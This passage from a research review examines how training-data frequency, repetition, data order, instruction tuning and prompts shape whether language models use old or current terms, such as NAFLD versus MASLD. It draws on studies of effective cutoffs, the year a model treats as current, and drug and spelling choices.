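A further test varied how often other texts agreed with a source. Each biography named an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, additional biographies with no named source supported one group's version over the other's, in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1. The researchers then tested the model on different people, each with one biography from each group. At 5:5 the model showed almost no preference, but as the imbalance grew it increasingly favored the version from the group that usually agreed with the majority. The same happened when the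 groups differed only in whether the newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

Li, Cao and colleagues varied the reliability of a source, not the frequency of the competing facts, which always appeared equally often in the test statements. The result suggests that frequency could affect term choice indirectly. If most of the corpus uses "NAFLD", a model might learn to give less weight to recent sources that use "MASLD". It might give those sources more weight if they agree with most of the corpus about everything else. The experiment used further training on invented text, and the researchers did not repeat it in pretraining.

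An appendix to *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that training a model on false versions of facts it already knew, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, only partly overwrote the originals, and that recall was inconsistent. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) measures such changes more precisely, using invented records whose values change from year to year. It counts an update as successful once the new value is more probable than any earlier value. For a renamed disease, this would mean training until "MASLD" was more probable than both "NAFLD" and "MAFLD".

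### Correcting the count for repetition

All of these experiments depend on how often a statement appeared during the model's training. Its count in a public corpus can be very different from that number, because developers filter their sources, remove duplicates and repeat some documents. A model may also train on only part of a source. The public version of RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, has 600 billion of the full set's 5 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers have not published exactly which part they used.

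FineWeb, a large web corpus, removes near-copies within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the corpus many times. Old pages have had more chances to be copied than new ones, which would favour superseded terms.

Many developers also finish pretraining with a smaller, selected mixture, as Ai2 did with OLMo 2. The corrected number of exposures to a term is

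E = Σ (passes over source s × occurrences in source s),

where the sum covers every source and the occurrences are those left after filtering. If the model reads only half of a source, the number of passes is 0.5.

In this invented example, the model reads the web text once and a late mixture four times.

| Source | Passes | Old term, occurrences | Current term, occurrences | Old term, exposures | Current term, exposures |
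|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 1 | 90,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Late mixture | 4 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 91,000 | 25,000 | 94,000 | 40,000 |

In the web text alone, the ratio of current-term to old-term counts is 0.22. Adding the late mixture once raises it to 0.27, and counting all four passes over the mixture raises it to 0.43. A model that matched these ratios exactly would use the current term 18%, 22% and 30% of the time. The increase from 18% to 30% comes entirely from frequency, before any effect of order. A researcher who counted only the web text might wrongly attribute it to recency weighting.

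The formula treats four passes over one document like four separate documents. This is a reasonable starting assumption because repeated and paraphrased passages reached similar final levels in the OLMo experiment, but that experiment followed the model for only about 1,000 steps after the passages last appeared.

### Effective cutoffs

Repetition can also make a model's knowledge older than its training cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For example, if the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text have a geometric mean of 0.25, its perplexity is 4.

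They collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, then averaged the results for each month after leaving out the most extreme 5%. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average, which is the month whose versions the model predicts best.

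For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they best predicted article versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in their training text dated from before 2023.

Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for such gaps. New web crawls contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and programs that remove duplicates often miss near-copies. For example, they kept two versions of an article on the Qing dynasty because the footnote numbers differed. FalconRW was trained only on RefinedWeb, which excludes Wikipedia's own site, yet it best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020.

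The Pile is useful for testing repetition because its developers included the 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. A second set of Pythia models was trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. These models lacked the first set's sharp minimum in March 2020, and their effective cutoff was earlier. The comparison is close to an experiment on exposure, since both sets were trained on the same sources with different amounts of repetition. However, it measures how well a model predicts whole articles, not which of two names it uses.

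The method could be adapted to names by changing only the name in a passage. If the "Kiev" version has a lower perplexity than the "Kyiv" version, the model assigns the old name a higher probability in that passage. As with other scores for names, researchers should compare total probabilities, not averages per token.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) later tested models' knowledge of recent events in *LLMLagBench* to find the earliest probable limit of their training data. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimated cutoffs for ten models from their financial knowledge and compared them with the developers' stated dates. Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge ended in February 2025, the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, although its training data extends to July 2025. Google's stated cutoff for Gemini, March 2026, also matched the measurement. OpenAI's official dates were earlier than the measured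 ones.

Stated cutoffs may therefore have become more accurate since 2024, but the two methods measure different things. An event test finds the latest period that a model has learned enough about, while *Dated Data* finds the period whose text the model predicts best. A model can answer questions about events in early 2025 even if it learned most of its vocabulary from text written before 2020.

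*ViAdminShift* (2026) asked models about administrative units that Vietnam's 2025 reform had merged into others. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of 16 models named only the old unit in 89% to 100% of answers. Many models knew about the reform when a question mentioned it, so undated questions alone would understate their knowledge. *ViAdminShift* suggests that early effective cutoffs and an abundance of older text may explain the old answers, but it did not measure any training data. Because the reform merged units, it also reclassified places rather than simply renaming them.

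### Training on text from different years

The age of the pretraining text still affects a model after further training on newer text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch to test several choices of data. Four used versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each of these four further on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, using examples from one year at a time, and tested it on examples from every year.

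Each year between the pretraining text and the test examples lowered scores by an average of 0.41 points, even when the later training used examples from the same period as the test. Models pretrained on newer text also did worse on older examples. A year's mismatch in the later training lowered scores much more, by 2.84 points. By analogy, instruction tuning on current vocabulary might strongly affect which terms a model uses without fully removing the influence of older pretraining text. Models with 20 million parameters lost only 0.08 points per year of pretraining mismatch, so the effect may grow with model size. The tasks involved classifying and summarising texts, and none tested a choice between names.

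*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training order more directly by training models on 114 Common Crawl snapshots one at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. It used 110 billion tokens for the first snapshot and divided the remaining training tokens equally among the others. Some models trained only on the new snapshot each month, while others also trained on earlier ones, a method called replay.

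The amount of older text replayed determines how strongly training favours recent text. At the 100th monthly snapshot, a model that trains equally on all snapshots takes 1% of that month's training text from each. If half of the text comes from the newest snapshot instead, each of the other 99 supplies about 0.5%, so the newest has roughly 100 times the weight of any other.

The table compares the perplexity of three such models with that of a reference model trained on all the snapshots together. Each of the three has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 440 billion tokens. Positive numbers mean worse predictions than the reference model's. The reference model was trained on only half as many tokens, so some of the three could do better than it.

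| Text used each month | Web text from earlier months | Web text from the same month | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot only | +8.5% | −1.1% | −0.2% | +7.3% |
| Half new, half earlier | +0.7% | +0.7% | +3.3% | +3.9% |
| Equal shares of all snapshots | +0.1% | +4.5% | +12.6% | +3.9% |

The documentation columns compare each model with the library versions closest in time to its latest training text. Replay improved predictions for NumPy, an older library that appears most in earlier snapshots, but worsened them for PyTorch, which changes faster and did not exist when the first snapshots were made. Favouring recent text can therefore help a model with new names while weakening its knowledge of subjects people mostly wrote about long ago.

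Forgetting was less of a problem for facts in Wikipedia. Li, Armandpour and colleagues measured perplexity on proper nouns in passages that had changed between versions. For earlier months, perplexity was 1.8% higher than the reference model's after training without replay, and 1.5% higher when half of the training text was old. Models often predicted a given month's text best years after training on that month's snapshot, probably because later snapshots repeated the same information. A model updated only on new text may therefore still predict an old name well, since new snapshots contain many old pages.

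These figures cover all the words or proper nouns in a text, so they don't show which of two names a model prefers. But the PyTorch documentation in this test runs from version 1.8 to version 2.4, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` during that period. Measuring the probability of both names after each monthly snapshot would show when the model switched to the new name and how replay affected the delay.

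**Adding newer text to finished models.** A small amount of new text can noticeably update a model. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining six models on educational web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Before and after this training, they tested the models on questions based on daily news. On questions about events after the cutoff, five of the six models improved, and the average F1 score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09.

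One set of new pages, with 6 billion tokens or about 0.14% of OLMo 2's original training, worked about as well as a set of 40 billion. Adding so little text would hardly change the overall ratio of a common old name to its replacement. However, most of the new events had no earlier version in the training text, so the experiment doesn't show that this amount of text could displace an established name.

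The average score also improved slightly on questions about events before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute this mainly to old pages in the new crawls, since only 30% to 40% of the web addresses had not appeared in an earlier crawl. Text collected after a renaming may therefore contain many more mentions of the old name.

Averages can hide many changes in opposite directions. OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. Guesses on such questions can easily change in either direction, so not all of these changes reflect learning or forgetting. A study of terms could likewise report how many pairs the model switches from the old name to the current one, and how many it switches the other way.

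**Models restricted to one period.** Leaving a term out of all the training text is the surest way to keep a model from learning it. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on books from five periods between 1750 and 1940, using 10 million tokens per period, in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They also trained copies of Llama 3 8B further on the same books. They tested the models on sentences with a word missing, taken from the Oxford English Dictionary, which dates each meaning of a word, and recorded whether the missing word was among a model's 100 most likely answers.

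The modified Llama models produced many more meanings from after their assigned period. For example, the version for 1750 to 1820 ranked "pound" first in a sentence about cars, while a model trained from scratch on the same books ranked it very low. So further training on text from one period had not removed what Llama had already learned about another. Old names could presumably survive training on new text in the same way. But being among 100 likely answers is a weak requirement, and a name can meet it without being the one a model normally uses.

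### Separating frequency from recency with checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a late training stage can show whether that stage had more influence than would be expected from its number of exposures. Researchers would measure how often the earlier checkpoint uses the current term in many term pairs, and estimate a and b from the exposures up to that point. They would then add the late-stage exposures, predict how often the later checkpoint uses the current terms, and compare the predictions with its measured usage.

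In the invented example, assume that a = 0 and b = 1. The model should use the current term 18% of the time before the late stage and 30% afterwards if only the number of exposures matters. Suppose that it actually uses the current term 50% of the time. If each late exposure counts w times as much as an early one, the ratio is

r = (20,000 + 20,000w) / (90,000 + 4,000w).

A 50% share means r = 1, which gives w ≈ 4.4, so each late exposure would have had about 4.4 times the influence of an early one. With w = 1, the formula gives the corrected ratio of 0.43.

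A value of w above 1 may have causes other than order. Developers choose late mixtures for their quality, and the preference for newspaper style suggests that models may learn more from some kinds of text. The late mixture may also contain more sentences that explain a renaming. Adjustments to the model usually get smaller towards the end of training, and Chang and colleagues found that smaller adjustments slow forgetting.

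Pairs with the same ratio of old to new terms in the late mixture as on the web provide a check. For these pairs, neither the extra exposures nor their position in training should move the model towards the current term. If the model still shifts towards it, the late stage probably affects term choice in another way, for example by teaching the model to write like recent reference works.

Training two copies of a model on the same documents in different orders would be a stronger test. The number of exposures and the quality of the text would be identical, so any consistent difference in which name the models use would come from order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models' internal activity encodes how recently they trained on something. This makes it plausible that order affects the choice of name, but doesn't show that it does.

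To control both frequency and order, researchers could give each of several hundred invented species an old name and a current name, and insert them into OLMo's pretraining data at ratios of 1:9, 1:1 and 9:1. For each ratio, one group of species would have its names mixed throughout, another would have the old name first, and a third would have the current name first. If the model's use of the current name followed the ratio in every group, frequency would be the main cause. If the model usually used whichever name came last, order would matter more. Adding a sentence containing "formerly known as" for half of the species would show how much a model learns from an explicit statement of the change.

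## Base models, instruction-tuned models and prompts compared

Two assistants pretrained on the same text can use different terms, because instruction tuning and prompt wording also affect the choice. None of the studies covered here measures either effect on superseded terms. The evidence comes from verb tenses, regional spelling, scientific vocabulary and drug names, so applying it to renamed diseases or species is an inference.

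### Two ways to find a model's current year

The closest comparison between counts and a model's behaviour concerns the year the model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that year in two ways.

The tense-based year is the first year for which a model is less likely to continue a prompt such as "In 1960 there" in the past tense ("was", "were") than in the present or future ("is", "are", "will"). On average, these five verbs together accounted for over 90% of the next-word probability in each of the 13 base models tested.

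The stated year is the average of a model's answers to ten direct prompts for the current year, such as "Today, the year is" for base models and "As of today, what is the year?" for tuned ones.

In the 13 base models, the tense-based year differed from the end of the training text by an average of 0.85 years. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years. For example, OLMo 2 7B best predicted Wikipedia text from September 2018, but its tense-based year was 2024. A model can apparently learn what year it is from a fairly small amount of recent text, even if most of the wording it learned is years older.

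### Predicting the tense from counts

Van Adrichem and colleagues built two count models to find out whether the tense-based year follows the training text. These models are tables of frequencies used like language models. The n-gram model counts how often each of the five verbs directly follows "In [year] there". The co-occurrence model counts how often a verb appears anywhere in the same sentence as "in [year]". Both use samples of OLMo 2's training text, covering 10,000 training steps from the main stage of pretraining and 5,500 from the late stage.

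The count model uses the ratio of present and future verbs to past verbs for each year. Its current year is the first year in which that ratio exceeds 1. A language model that matched the counts and had no separate bias toward either tense (an intercept *a* of zero in the regression on count ratios) would switch tense in the same year.

| | Current year, main stage | Current year, late stage |
|---|---|---|
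| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| N-gram counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models and both sets of counts moved to a later year between the main and late training stages. The counts also helped predict the probabilities of the two tenses in individual years. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared predictions from the counts with a baseline that used the overall share of each tense and ignored the year. For OLMo 2 1B after the main stage, the average logarithmic penalty was 0.34 with the n-gram counts and 0.74 with the baseline. The counts gave a lower penalty than the baseline in all eight comparisons, by 0.28 to 0.42 after the main stage and 0.12 to 0.21 after the late stage.

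This is good correlational evidence because the counts come from the models' own training text and from the same context as the prompt. However, it covers only one family of models and two stages, and the late stage also differed in text quality.

The late-stage counts leave out the main training stage, but the finished base models had learned from both stages. Although the main stage is much larger, both models switched tense within a year of the late-stage counts. One possible reason is recency weighting. Another is that the main stage contains so few sentences about 2022 to 2024 that a little late-stage text was enough to change the tense ratios for those years. Counting both stages together would help to separate these explanations. If the combined counts also switched tense in 2023 or 2024, frequency alone could explain the shift.

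### What instruction tuning changed

Before tuning, the stated year varied widely across prompts. OLMo 2 1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave them an average probability of only 6%. The stated year also didn't match the most common year in the pretraining text. In phrases such as "In 2008", the most common year was 2008 in the main stage and 2010 in the late stage, but OLMo 2 7B's answers averaged 2016 after both.

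After the first step of tuning, both models answered every prompt with 2023, which was also the most frequent year in the tuning data. The average probability of that answer was 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger one. The tense-based year hardly changed during tuning.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tuned OLMo 2 1B again on altered data. In one version, they removed every example that contained a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The tuned model answered 2021 to nine of the ten prompts and gave no year for the other. Tuning therefore made the answers consistent even without years in the data, but the years in the data determined which year the model gave.

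In eight other versions, every year in the tuning data was shifted forward or back by a constant. The target year is 2023 plus the shift.

| Shift in years | Target | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
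| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year followed the tuning data almost perfectly. The tense-based year matched its target exactly in only one version, and van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that it resists tuning. That is clearly true for shifts into the past, but shifts of 18 and 35 years into the future moved it to 2040 and 2050. Even so, across the years from 1900 to 2250, these two models' tense probabilities fitted their targets worse than always giving each tense a probability of one half. Tuning had evidently disturbed the link between years and tenses without moving it cleanly to a new date.

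### What the prompt changed

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues used system prompts to tell models that it was a particular year, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. They had tuned one version of OLMo 2 1B on examples with this kind of prompt. Its stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its tense-based year matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

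The contrast was less extreme in some other models. Qwen 3.5 27B matched the prompt in 100% of cases when the prompt stated the year and 53.3% when it indicated the year through tense. The 9B version scored 100% and 1.1%. Gemma 3 4B matched the prompt more often when the year was indicated through tense (39.9%) than when it was stated (23.1%). Larger models were not consistently easier to shift with a prompt.

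Editing a model's weights directly also affected the two years separately. Edits aimed at the tense-based year brought it within six years of each of the eight targets tested but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

### What this suggests for old and new terms

The tense-based year is analogous to the term a model uses unprompted, and the stated year is analogous to its answer to "What is NAFLD now called?" If terms behave the same way, instruction tuning could easily correct the direct answer while unprompted use stays close to the proportions in the pretraining text. A developer who tested only direct questions would then overestimate how often the model uses the current term.

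The analogy between verb tenses and disease names is weak. "Was" and "is" are both current words, and the year in the sentence determines which is right, whereas an authority has replaced "NAFLD" with "MASLD". Verb tenses also appear in almost every sentence, so models get far more training on them than on any disease name. A preference between two rare names may be much easier to change. In the experiments on deprecated functions, fairly light training removed most uses of the old names.

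The system prompt in the year study gave a date but didn't mention verb tenses. Similarly, telling a model that it is 2026 without mentioning terms may do little to update its vocabulary. An instruction to write "MASLD" is more direct, and the code experiments suggest that models usually follow such instructions when given good documentation with them.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested for outdated answers more directly. They asked about 18 recurring facts, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics, with three wordings for each. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave a real but older answer to 81% of the prompts and a current one to 4%. After tuning, the models gave a current answer to 25% of the prompts and declined to answer 54%, so part of the fall in older answers came from not answering. The prompt format may also explain some of the difference, because the base models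 completed sentences while the tuned models answered questions.

Tuning can make answers more current without the prompt mentioning a date. *Set the Clock* (2024) reports that further training Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022 improved its answers to time-sensitive questions for those years more than prompting did. The paper suggests the training made recent knowledge from pretraining easier to retrieve. If that also applies to terminology, tuning on current answers about one subject might make a model more likely to use current terms in another.

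### The same drug under two names

Changing the prompt can change which name a model uses, even when its training text stays the same. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found this for drug names in *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of mental health advice. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, mostly about psychiatric conditions such as depression or panic disorder. Each had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a loved one, or a person described themselves. They asked five questions about each version, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. They sent every prompt three times to 41 models from eight developers, without a system prompt, and collected 35,055 answers.

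They then searched the answers for three drugs and their best-known brand names. The table shows how often the brand name appeared in answers that mentioned the drug by either name.

| Drug (brand) | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Person asking for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 16.5% | 29.2% | 35.3% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13.4% | 31.1% | 36.7% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67.1% | 84.8% | 85.0% |

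For sertraline, the models mostly added the brand name to the generic one. Only 49 of the 5,974 answers that mentioned the drug used "Zoloft" alone. The brand name more clearly replaced the generic one for lisdexamfetamine. Among answers that mentioned that drug, "Vyvanse" appeared alone in 8% of those to clinicians and 33% of those to people asking for themselves.

Who is asking may be only part of the reason for the difference. The clinician's version used the clipped style of medical notes, while the patient's was casual and contained spelling mistakes. The clinician also named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a condition, but the patient did so in only seven. The percentages combine all the models and cases, and sertraline came up in 3,219 answers to clinicians but only 1,349 to people asking for themselves. Some of the gap could reflect which models and cases produced those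 mentions. Comparing answers from the same model on the same case would remove this problem.

"Sertraline" and "Zoloft" are both in current use, so neither name has replaced the other. "Zoloft" may be more common in patients' writing than in clinical notes, so separate counts for each kind of text might explain the results, as with the translation programs that switched between "Kyiv" and "Kiev".

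A patient's casual question might similarly lead a model to use superseded terms such as "Asperger's" more often than a clinical note would. A study could test this by separately varying who is asking, the writing style and whether the prompt names a diagnosis.

### What matched base and tuned models show

Several developers release a base model together with its tuned version, so researchers can compare word choice before and after tuning. Nayeem and Rafiei made this comparison for American and British English in five model families. In all five, the tuned version had a stronger preference for American forms than the base version.

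Nayeem and Rafiei also counted American and British forms in 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and other late training. Of 28.9 million matching words, 76% were American. In data that teaches a model which answers people prefer or consider safe, the share was 81%. These figures are close to the 73% to 77% they found for spellings in the web, encyclopedia and mixed pretraining corpora, so the late training data may only have reinforced an existing preference. But the public datasets are not necessarily the ones used to tune these five model families, and Nayeem and Rafiei say that showing a causal effect would require a controlled experiment.

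Tuning could also widen the gap by making models more confident in general. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident in their answers on every benchmark tested, but did not consistently make them more accurate. Greater confidence would strengthen the preference for whichever term the base model already favored, including an old one.

In the following invented example, one tuned model differs from the base model only in being more certain, so its odds are the square of the base model's. The other has gained a preference for current terms, which triples the odds that it uses the current term.

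| Share of the current term in the base model | After greater certainty | After a shift towards current terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

If researchers tested only pairs in which the current term was already more likely than the old one, they could mistake greater certainty for an updated vocabulary. To tell the two apart, they also need pairs in which the old term was more likely.

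Tuning can also make some words far more common. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned version, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is over 8,000%, but the exact figure is unreliable because the base version used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words.

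Juzek and Ward think that human feedback is the most plausible cause. In this kind of training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. To test this, they showed participants 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and asked which they preferred. In 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the words that had become more common. The preference was small, and when that version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. The two Llama models also differ in ways other than human feedback, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

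People who rate answers might likewise prefer a familiar disease name to a new one, or the reverse. The abstracts would be unsuitable for testing this, since a 2020 abstract on fatty liver would usually contain the old name in its first half and would predate the current name.

Base and instruction-tuned models also differ in how strongly the wording of a prompt carries over into the answer. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reports that tuning increased the overlap between a model's grammar and that of the preceding text, especially for common grammatical patterns. The study covers grammar, not vocabulary, but its result is a reason to test both versions of a model on prompts with and without the old term.

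### How to isolate the effect of instruction tuning

A direct test would use the same pairs of terms on a base model and on the tuned version built from it. OLMo 2 is suitable because its pretraining and tuning data are both public. The test needs three measurements:

- the base model's probabilities for the two terms after a neutral opening
- the tuned model's probabilities after exactly the same opening
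- the tuned model's probabilities when the opening is part of an ordinary question and answer

Comparing the base and tuned models on the same unfinished sentence shows the effect of tuning on the model itself. Comparing the tuned model's results on unfinished sentences with its results on chat questions shows the effect of the chat format. If researchers tested the base model only on unfinished sentences and the tuned model only on questions, they couldn't separate these effects.

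A study should also count both terms in the tuning data, with separate totals for requests and answers. A user who writes "Does my son have Asperger's?" adds to the count of the old term, but the model learns what to write mainly from the answer. Preference data also needs separate totals for preferred and rejected answers. When a rater prefers an answer with "MASLD" to one with "NAFLD", training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, so a combined total would hide the effect.

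Tuning data will usually contain very few mentions of either term compared with the corrected exposure count from pretraining. In the earlier invented example, the model had 94,000 exposures to the old term and 40,000 to the current one. If the tuning answers add 10 mentions of the old term and 40 of the current one, the ratio of current to old stays at 0.43. Suppose the current term's share of answers still rose from 30% to 60%. To explain that rise, each mention in the tuning data would need about 4,000 times the influence of a mention in pretraining. Such a large difference would suggest that tuning had changed the model's writing more generally.

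Researchers could check this by altering the tuning data, as van Adrichem and colleagues did with years. They would tune one copy of the base model on the original data, a second on the data without the examples that mention either term, and a third on the data with the two terms swapped. If the second copy still moved towards the current term, the mentions could not be the cause. If the first and third copies moved in opposite directions, that would show that the mentions matter. These changes would affect far fewer examples than removing every year did, so the copies should otherwise be very similar.

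### System prompts, house style and web search

Flathers and colleagues point out that consumer products add system prompts, safety layers, memory of earlier conversations and often web search, so users may see different answers from the ones in their audit. Any of these additions can introduce a term or favour one term over another.

A system prompt may contain the date, as Llama 3's does, or rules of house style, such as a hospital's preferred disease names or a newspaper's spelling of cities. In Nayeem and Rafiei's tests, a general instruction to use British English only partly worked. The share of answers to encyclopedic questions that were mainly in American English fell from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM 2, a much smaller model. Listing the preferred names would be safer than an instruction to "use current medical terminology", which might also work only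 partly because the model has to work out which words it applies to.

When an assistant searches the web, the wording of the pages it finds may affect its choice of term more than the pretraining counts do. A recent guideline could lead it to write "MASLD" even if the underlying model would have written "NAFLD", while an article from 2015 could have the opposite effect. If a user wrote "Asperger's" in an earlier conversation, memory can likewise lead the assistant to use that term.

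The pretraining data of these assistants is usually private, so researchers can't compare the terms an assistant uses with how often those terms appear in the data. They can at least send questions to the model directly, without a system prompt or search, and then add one feature at a time. The model may also change between tests. Only five of the 41 models in the mental health audit came in a fixed, dated version, and developers can update some of the others without notice. A study that follows an assistant over several months should therefore repeat the same questions on an open model with fixed weights.
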